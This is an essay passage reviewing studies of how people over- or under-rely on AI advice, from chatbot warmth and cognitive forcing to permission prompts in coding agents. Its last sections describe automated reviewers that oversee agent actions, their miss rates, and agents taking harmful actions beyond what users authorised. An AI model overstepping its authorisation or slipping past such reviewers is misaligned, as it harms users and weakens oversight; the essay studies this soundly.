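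Speed can also look like confidence. In *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming studied how people judge a machine's confidence from its behaviour, where a fast response is one sign of certainty. Speed is a reasonable guide with people, who usually hesitate when they are unsure. But a chatbot's delay depends largely on the length of its answer and how busy the servers are, so the café owner learns little from an instant reply. Speed is still one of the first things a product team would improve to make the assistant easier to use.

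In a test of chatbot warmth, Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could also question the chatbot, click a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

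Half of the study's design varied the chatbot's tone. The researchers wrote neutral answers and had a model rewrite them in a warm style without changing the claims. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its tone was warm.

The greeting and the closing offer also made the warm answers longer, so some of the effect may be due to length. The contrast in tone was modest. Participants gave the warm chatbot an average warmth rating of 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78, so they found even the "neutral" version fairly warm. Earlier research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted language-model financial adviser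 more than its alternatives, although its guidance was worse.

Some participants looked up every answer and others looked up none. This depended more on their general trust in chatbots than on the answer in front of them, which may be the study's most useful finding for designers. However, the researchers asked about general trust only at the end, so some of the ratings may reflect what had happened during the experiment. The web search button was always next to the chatbot, so making verification easy was not enough to make everyone verify. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but people who visited ordinary websites were not. This may be partly because the researchers wrote most of the questions around topics on which websites give conflicting or almost-right answers.

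### When there is always an answer

In all of these experiments, people had to pick an answer. In real life they can also admit that they don't know, which is often the most valuable thing to do. The café owner may call a lawyer if she can't make sense of clause 31, but if an assistant gives her a clear account of it, she may never notice that she doesn't know enough to judge it herself.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They chose six questions so that the AI would be wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films that people rarely write about online, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank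 or say that they didn't know.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time. Among those who could ask the AI, the figure was 6 per cent. The live tool had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers and got 44 and 3 per cent. In the later experiments, some participants also gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The third of these payment experiments had the advice appear automatically, which made little difference. The second, with 843 people, gives a clear view of where the answers went. Out of every 100 questions:

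| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI available, no payment | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, payment | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI available, payment | 8 | 16 | 76 |

Without payment, people with access to the AI admitted ignorance 30 fewer times, giving answers instead, but they also gave 17 fewer right answers. Some people must have given up right answers that they knew or would have guessed. Payment made people ask the AI less often (4.5 times over six questions, down from 5.3) and helped them a little. Even so, under the payment rule, people with the AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for those without it.

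Only one experiment measured confidence. Without payment, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. The researchers had told the model to keep its answers short in these experiments, so an answer evidently doesn't need length or charm to be convincing.

These results could still reflect sensible delegation, even though the advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know which model had produced the advice, and many of them would have been used to assistants that usually get film questions right. When the researchers tried three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone who expects an assistant to be right three times in four is wrong about this one, but given that expectation, she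 is behaving sensibly when she stops saying "I don't know".

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But people could also keep the same threshold and become more confident, and their confidence ratings did rise. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. If the threshold has moved, reminding people that they are allowed to decline might help, but if they are overconfident, they need to learn how unreliable the tool is on this kind of question. The researchers also didn't test an AI that is usually right, where fewer "I don't know" responses could be a benefit.

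### A usable system and a willingness to skip the checks

Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews and is meant to keep them from accepting AI output too easily. It has compulsory checkpoints, which are a kind of cognitive forcing. The user has to approve the search strategy before the tool retrieves any papers, choose which papers to include, and validate the final report.

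Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short tutorial, used the tool for about 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Twenty-seven of them (42.9 per cent) rated its usability highly. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they would trust the tool's summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (34.9 per cent) chose one of the top two points, another 22 were neutral and 19 gave low ratings.

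Strikingly, a third of the participants said this after only 15 minutes with a tool designed around checking. But they were only saying what they would be willing to do, and nobody recorded whether they opened the cited papers or noticed any errors. People may check more carefully when their own names are on a review, though they may also check less than they claim to.

The survey provides even less evidence that usability caused the trust. Islam and colleagues don't report whether the people who liked the interface were the ones who would skip the checks. They do report a weak correlation (0.30) between trust in unchecked output and expected time savings. Nobody had finished a real review, so the researchers reasonably treat the expected savings as partly a sign of general enthusiasm for AI. They also conclude that the checkpoints did not make the interface unworkable. To know that, they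 would have needed to compare the tool with a version without checkpoints, and fewer than half of the participants rated the tool highly.

Their more modest conclusion is sound. A good usability score doesn't show that people are checking the system's answers, and a user can click through a compulsory checkpoint without reading anything. If the café owner has to tick a box that says "I have compared this summary with my lease", the record of her tick gives the developer only another superficial cue, because she can tick the box without comparing the two.

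### When people see a system fail

The factors discussed so far increase trust, but watching a model perform, mistakes included, can greatly reduce it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people chose, with money at stake, whether to base forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. One task, for example, was to predict how well business students would do. The model made better forecasts than people did, though it still made mistakes. People who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

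One explanation, which Stanton and Jensen take from earlier reviews, is that people expect machines to be flawless, so an error contradicts what they believed about the machine. They already expect people to make mistakes, so another one changes little. Stanton and Jensen also cite evidence that trust in more humanlike machines falls less after errors. If so, a warm manner could make people more likely to accept a wrong answer and also lead them to lose less trust when they discover the error.

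The quiz tournament shows both reactions among people who knew their subject. Gor and colleagues recruited 23 experienced players in nine teams, along with 16 AI agents that other people had built from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, any player or AI teammate could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

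This looks like the behaviour that Dietvorst and colleagues described, but here it was mostly justified. The AI agents were wrong in 29.4 per cent of their interruptions and the humans in 20.0 per cent of theirs. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Teams muted too late more often than too early, with 73 per cent of the mutings coming after the best moment and 18 per cent before it. Abandoning a system after an error is a mistake only if the alternative is worse, as it was for the forecasters.

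The teams also didn't dismiss a muted AI teammate completely. In the other part of the game, players agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with explanations, and then gave a final answer. They still saw suggestions from AI teammates they had muted, and could use them. Trusting an AI's knowledge but not its timing when it interrupts is a good example of the specific trust that Lee and See recommended.

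In this part, the teams were right 42.8 per cent of the time at first and 81.7 per cent after seeing the AI answers. Gor and colleagues report that underreliance was more common than overreliance, at 3.9 per cent against 1.7 per cent. The two figures have different bases. The 3.9 per cent is a share of 998 cases in which the team began with a wrong answer, or none, and at least one AI had the right one. The 1.7 per cent is a share of 666 cases in which the team began with the right answer. That makes about 39 missed opportunities and 11 good answers thrown away. (The bases add up to 1,664, although the paper reports 1,440 answers in total, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

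Both rates are low partly because many of the cases were easy. In 820 of the 998 cases, the team was unsure of its first answer and had little reason to keep it. When a team was confident and wrong, it rejected the correct AI answer 16.9 per cent of the time. Similarly, in 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team's correct answer, so there was little pressure to change it.

The comparison between underreliance and overreliance changes once these cases are separated:

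| Did either AI agree with the team's first answer? | Team began wrong and missed the right answer | Team began right and switched to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| No | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

When neither AI supported them, the teams were far more likely to abandon a right answer than to miss a correction. About half of the missed corrections came from 31 cases in which one AI had agreed with the team's wrong answer. Gor and colleagues count these as underreliance because the team ignored the AI that was right. But the team also accepted the output of the AI that was wrong, which is overreliance by the usual definition. The numbers in two of the cells are small, and agreement was not randomly assigned. Still, the headline figures don't prove that skilled people mainly trust AI too little. These players seem to have been strongly influenced by any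 AI that agreed with them, and to have doubted themselves when none did.

The teams also learned to choose better when their two AI teammates disagreed, picking the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early in the tournament and 75.0 per cent by the end. They had good conditions for learning, because they found out within moments whether an answer was right and could see which AI had given it.

The café owner has no such help. If the assistant misspells her name, she will see it immediately and may trust the rest of the page less, much as the operators Muir and Moray studied lost trust over faults that did not affect performance. But she may not discover for five years that it omitted the renewal clause. A developer who responds to complaints will therefore tend to fix misspelled names first, and users will trust the summaries more even though the omissions remain.

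## What checking costs, and whether added effort is worth it

The café owner could find a missing renewal clause by comparing the summary with the lease before she signs, but that takes time, and she uses the assistant to save time. The developer can let her decide whether to compare them, make her slow down, or make the comparison quicker.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people slow down. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. People chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was low in carbohydrates.

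The experiment compared six designs:

- **No AI:** people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with estimates of how many carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar it would taste.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same, but the AI also gave a confidence figure when it was unsure.
- **On demand (forcing):** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
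- **Update (forcing):** people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait (forcing):** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. The table puts the two simple explanation designs in one group and the three forcing designs in another. The first three rows are about finding the ingredient to remove, and the rest are average ratings out of five.

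| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

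Forcing cut overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. It made no difference to accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was right three times in four, the figures imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with simple explanations and 67 per cent with forcing. People in the forcing group seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

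On the whole decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, and that could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking users for their own answer works better than making them wait.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance, and forcing did not make the task feel harder. The main evidence is that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Comfortable designs might make people careless, but it might also be that people who noticed the AI's mistakes then trusted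 it less, whichever design they used.

Even mild dislike could matter when people are free to abandon a product, and the participants were not free to do so. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that professionals in medicine and law may put up with friction, but he expects consumers to drop systems that demand mental effort, however much that effort improves their decisions.

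Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent in the upper half. In the lower half, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the share of decisions that were entirely correct rose with forcing from 2 to 11 per cent in the upper half and from 3 to 6 per cent in the lower half. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do better.

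The gap between the halves may be smaller than this suggests. When the AI was wrong, success in finding the ingredient to remove rose from 8 to 29 per cent in the upper half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the lower half, which is nearly the same gain. The researchers compared the designs within each half, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't establish that the halves differ.

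Only the people who enjoy thinking rated the forcing designs significantly lower. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while the other half's stayed at 3.93. The people who enjoy thinking also benefit most from these designs, so a developer who acts on their complaints might remove something that helps them.

### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will do neither and accept the answer. This could be why explanations made so little difference on the law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, since following an argument about a passage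 is roughly as hard as answering the question. On this account, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

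In the first experiment, highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Tracing a highlighted line through a large maze is far easier than searching for the way out, whereas people can see the answer to a small maze for themselves.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to work through them step by step. They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighting, and about as much as people who had no explanation. In the third experiment, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the AI's wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth, people overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of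 one cent. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall and conclude that the answer is wrong, but they can't tell from a highlighted word in a hotel review whether the review is fake. The blue path is even less realistic, because a program that can detect when its path crosses a wall could use this to correct the answer.

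Some checks on a lease summary are fairly similar to the maze task. If each sentence links to the clause behind it, the café owner can find a wrong rent figure in seconds. But the links don't reveal the missing renewal clause, because no sentence in the summary mentions it. To make that omission easy to find, the developer would have to list the clauses that the summary leaves out.

### How long a check is worth making

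A simple model, with invented numbers, can illustrate when some checking is better than none. The café owner asks her assistant to prepare an order for a supplier, and then checks it for $e$ minutes. Each minute costs her $c$. The assistant is right with probability $a$, and an error that she misses costs her $L$. The number $k$ is how fast checking catches errors. Her expected cost is

$$\text{total cost} = c\,e + (1-a)\,L\,\exp(-k\,e)$$

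The first part is the cost of her time, which rises steadily. The second is the expected loss from errors she hasn't caught, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. She should stop when another moment of checking would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

$$e^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{k\,(1-a)\,L}{c}\right)$$

If this is negative, she should not check at all.

Suppose an error costs £100, a minute of her time costs £1, and $k$ is 1, so that each minute of checking catches about 63 per cent of the remaining errors. If the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, she should check for about 1.6 minutes, which cuts her expected cost, including her time, from £5 to £2.61. If she checked for five minutes, it would be £5.03, slightly more than if she had not checked. If the assistant is right 99.5 per cent of the time, her expected loss without checking is only 50p,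 and no amount of checking is worth the time.

So there is a middle optimum, a kind of Goldilocks zone for effort, only when $k(1-a)L$ is greater than $c$. In words, the first moments of checking must save money faster than they cost it. This fails if the assistant is accurate enough, if errors are cheap enough, or if checking is slow enough:

| Accuracy | Speed of checking ($k$) | Best checking time | Cost with no checking | Cost with best checking |
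|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 3.0 minutes | £20.00 | £4.00 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.6 minutes | £5.00 | £2.61 |
| 99.5% | 1 | none | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| 95% | 0.1 | none | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6 minutes | £5.00 | £0.84 |

The last two rows show why the maze results matter for design. Forcing is meant to raise $e$, the time people spend, while a good explanation raises $k$. When checks are slow, a developer who makes the café owner spend longer on them leaves her worse off, even though the assistant is wrong one time in 20. When checks are fast, she can remove most of the expected loss in under 40 seconds and has a reason to do so without being forced.

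She can work out how long to check only if she knows roughly how accurate the assistant is and what an error would cost. If its true accuracy is 95 per cent but she believes it is 99 per cent, she will not check, and her expected cost will be £5 instead of £2.61. If she believes it is 80 per cent, she will check for three minutes, and her expected cost will be £3.25. She also won't check if she underestimates the cost of a wrong order and puts it at £20. Trusting too much is the more expensive mistake here, but trusting too little can be more expensive in other cases. If the assistant is right 99.5 per cent of the time and she checks for three minutes, she pays about £3 to avoid an expected loss of 50p.

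A compulsory check imposes the same value of $e$ on every task. A 1.6-minute check would help with the assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, but would more than triple the time lost when using the one that is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Even that benefit assumes that people really check. Someone who clicks through a compulsory checkpoint, as users of CoSLR could, or approves a permission prompt without reading it, spends time on the check without catching any errors.

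The model also leaves out the option of doing the task without AI. Suppose a mistake about a lease would cost £20,000, the summary is right 95 per cent of the time, and checking is slow, with $k$ at 0.1. The best checking time is then 46 minutes, and the expected cost is £56. If she could read the lease properly in 40 minutes, she would do better to ignore the summary.

The model is unrealistic in other ways. It treats all errors as equally easy to find, but rereading a summary won't reveal a clause it left out. It assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer, though forcing seems to have done that in the meal experiment. It also counts only the user's losses. When a mistake would mostly harm somebody else, such as a patient or a job applicant, the amount of checking that suits the user may be too little. This is a better argument for compulsory friction than the user's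 convenience.

### Adding effort only where it helps

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Other researchers have tried to reduce the friction or adjust it to the user.

Partial explanations, which show some of the reasoning behind an answer and leave the user to work out the rest, are one way to reduce the added effort. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested them in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition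 gained more from the explanations.

This is what Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts. A full explanation of a path lets people check every step, so hiding part of it makes checking harder. A partial explanation might still be better where a full one persuades people without helping them check, but these tasks didn't test that.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed a simulated AI's behaviour according to how much each user trusted it at the time. Each participant worked through 30 problems, which were school science questions for laypeople and diagnoses for doctors. On each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

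Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how often they accepted its wrong diagnoses and rejected its right ones. When they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, they switched to it 26 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. When the diagnosis was right, they rejected it 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers therefore gave people different support when their trust was very low or very high. When trust was below five, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. At those moments, underreliance fell by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task and the AI, and accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent. When trust was above eight, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. Overreliance then fell by 10 to 23 per cent, and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent. Showing the same kinds of text on every problem worked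 less well, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made worse decisions than doctors who never saw them.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delay alone with laypeople. When trust was high, a ten-second pause before people could give their final answer reduced overreliance. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds before its advice did not help.

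They then repeated the test of adaptive explanations with a real language model, the fairly small LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group:

| | No added support | Support adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Underreliance, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These are large gains for a few extra sentences, but the groups were small, and the earlier tests with doctors had only 20 people in each group. The support may also have changed people's later trust. If so, the moments of low or high trust may have come from different kinds of people in each group, which would make the comparison less reliable than random assignment normally makes it.

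The greater obstacle is that the method needs a trust rating after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from each session's history, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings, and no method identified moments of very low or very high trust well. Participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas the café owner doesn't learn it when she asks about a lease.

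Low trust can be justified. An assistant that argues for its answers whenever a user becomes doubtful will do so even when she has good reason to doubt them. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may likewise be no problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They suggest that later systems should compare trust with trustworthiness, which would require each system to have a measure of its own reliability on the task at hand.

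A developer could instead react to what users do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links greater overreliance to five patterns of behaviour, including repeatedly pasting the model's answers into a document and scrolling through text quickly. It proposes small interventions when these occur, such as highlighting the names and numbers in pasted text to prompt the user to verify them. This approach needs no trust rating, but the patterns are only correlated with overreliance. For example, someone may paste an answer quickly because she has already checked it.

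### Forcing people to think about a language model's work

Most of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a short answer. Language models also produce plans and long drafts, which take much more effort to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts together for five writing tasks. In one task, the AI had turned nearly a thousand words of product reviews into a 500-word analysis. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

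People first judged how ready the work was, then went through one of four procedures, and then judged it again:

- One group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed.
- Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining it with the what-if exercise brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Yet people thought the what-if exercise was more helpful.

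This is the best sign so far that the trade-off between effort and overreliance isn't fixed, since a well-aimed question can reduce overreliance without making the work feel harder. But the exercise suited questions about the plan because all the planted errors were in the plans. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately left out errors that arise only when the AI writes the draft, which such questions might not reveal. For example, the café owner's assistant could have a sensible plan to "list all costly clauses" and still miss one in the draft.

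*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with six that took more effort to use. Twenty-four people used them for short writing tasks. One chatbot required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt. Another made people draft their own response before it replied. A third hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once, and a fourth showed its answer for 15 seconds at a time. The fifth gave only one sentence per turn, and the sixth answered only with questions.

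All six designs increased workload and the time people took, but they also strengthened people's sense that the writing was their own. Effects on memory varied between designs. The study was not designed to measure whether people caught errors, so its results are limited evidence about overreliance. Chen and Gero found that friction could keep people involved when they spent the effort on forming or interpreting a response, but got in the way when they spent the effort on satisfying the rule or operating the interface. A contract assistant might ask the café owner which three terms worry her most before it shows the summary. That would take about as long as a 30-second wait and give her something to look for.

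### Whether forcing is only an interruption

In a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says she is disappointed by research on forcing. If people decide better just because someone interrupted them, she argues, they were hardly thinking before, and researchers learn little from this about how to help people who are already thinking. She expects it to be harder to help people who reason carefully from mistaken beliefs or intuitions.

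Hullman partly answers her own objection. She argues that the decisions matter, and that if a simple interruption has a large effect, researchers should say so rather than credit a new explanation that came with it. A comment under the post proposes measuring the effect of a plain interruption and using it as the baseline for more elaborate designs. Another commenter replies that stopping to think is harder than it sounds because people rarely interrupt themselves, and recalls arriving at work after a 45-minute drive and realising that none of it had registered.

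The baseline is a good idea, and it makes some of the evidence on forcing harder to interpret. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 15 seconds before answering when they showed a supporting explanation. They would have needed a group that waited just as long after seeing the advice, but got no explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the delay. In the meal experiment, one of the three forcing designs was a 30-second wait, and the other two did not do significantly better.

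Her point about harder cases also has some support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, so unwillingness to think may be part of the reason. Lack of knowledge could be another, since even in the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in only about half of the meals on which the AI failed. More attention could not have corrected every error. If the café owner doesn't know what an indemnity is, reading clause 31 for half a minute won't tell her whether the assistant has described it correctly. She needs a definition, an example of what an indemnity could cost her, or a lawyer's advice.

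## What happens when the systems are in daily use

In most of the experiments described so far, people used a design for a single session and could not switch it off. At work, people see the same prompts for months. If the prompts annoy them, they can often change the settings or stop reading them.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Suppose the café owner asks one to add online booking to her website. The agent reads the site's files without asking, because reading changes nothing. Before it edits a file or runs a command, it stops and shows her what it is about to do. She can approve the step, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask about such commands again. If she approves, the agent continues until its next edit or command, then stops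 again.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default until August 2026. They had to approve every file change and every command it typed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). One prompt takes a few seconds to read, but building a booking page may take dozens of steps, and the café owner may not know whether a command that empties a folder will also delete her old bookings.

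Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. Someone who reads every command will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but they may do so just because they would prefer a different design, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

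Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do a coding exercise. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous could run.) Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

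| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted database, and developers may be more careful with their own code. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session may be partly because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of those still answering later on. Even so, 17 per cent is a poor result for commands that Anthropic had chosen to be clearly dangerous.

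Many users avoid the approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow every command and another 43 per cent whose rules are broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The prompts may therefore have left some people less protected than a less demanding system would have.

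### How approval changes with experience

People also approve differently as they get used to the tool. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

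Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the change would make sense as a way to save effort when most steps are harmless and easy to undo. It works less well when the agent might delete a database, because the user may interrupt too late.

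The interruptions are also weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they seem. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify them, and by that classification 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve every step have less need to interrupt, since they can object at the next prompt. People who never grew comfortable with the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

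### Fewer prompts and automated review

Developers have reduced permission prompts in two main ways. The first is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely but can't reach the rest of the computer or the internet without permission. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures come from different products and kinds of use, so they don't show which sandbox is better.

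A sandbox reduces the harm an error can do, so some checks become unnecessary. If the café owner's agent can change only a copy of her website, she doesn't need to judge each command. She can look at the finished page before it replaces the old one.

A second model can review the actions that fall outside the sandbox, so that fewer of them interrupt a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from internal use at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three needed a person.

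When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it also returns the refusal to the agent, which usually tries something else. It goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Because the agent usually handles the refusal, the user may never see that a harmless command was wrongly blocked. This partly avoids the problem Parasuraman and Riley described, in which frequent false alarms teach people to ignore a detector.

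An early version of auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic explains that in these misses, auto mode's reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" her files, for example, has not necessarily agreed to lose the old versions.

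In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It supports the decision partly with data from sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In that group, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures also leave out how often each kind of session was flagged, so they can't show which mode causes less harm overall.

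The case for auto mode is strongest for people who would otherwise approve everything. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command, and still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes. Most of this evidence comes from companies measuring their own products. The user also has to trust the automated reviewer as well as the agent, and she can judge the reviewer only from published tests or the few mistakes she notices.

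### When the finished work is wrong

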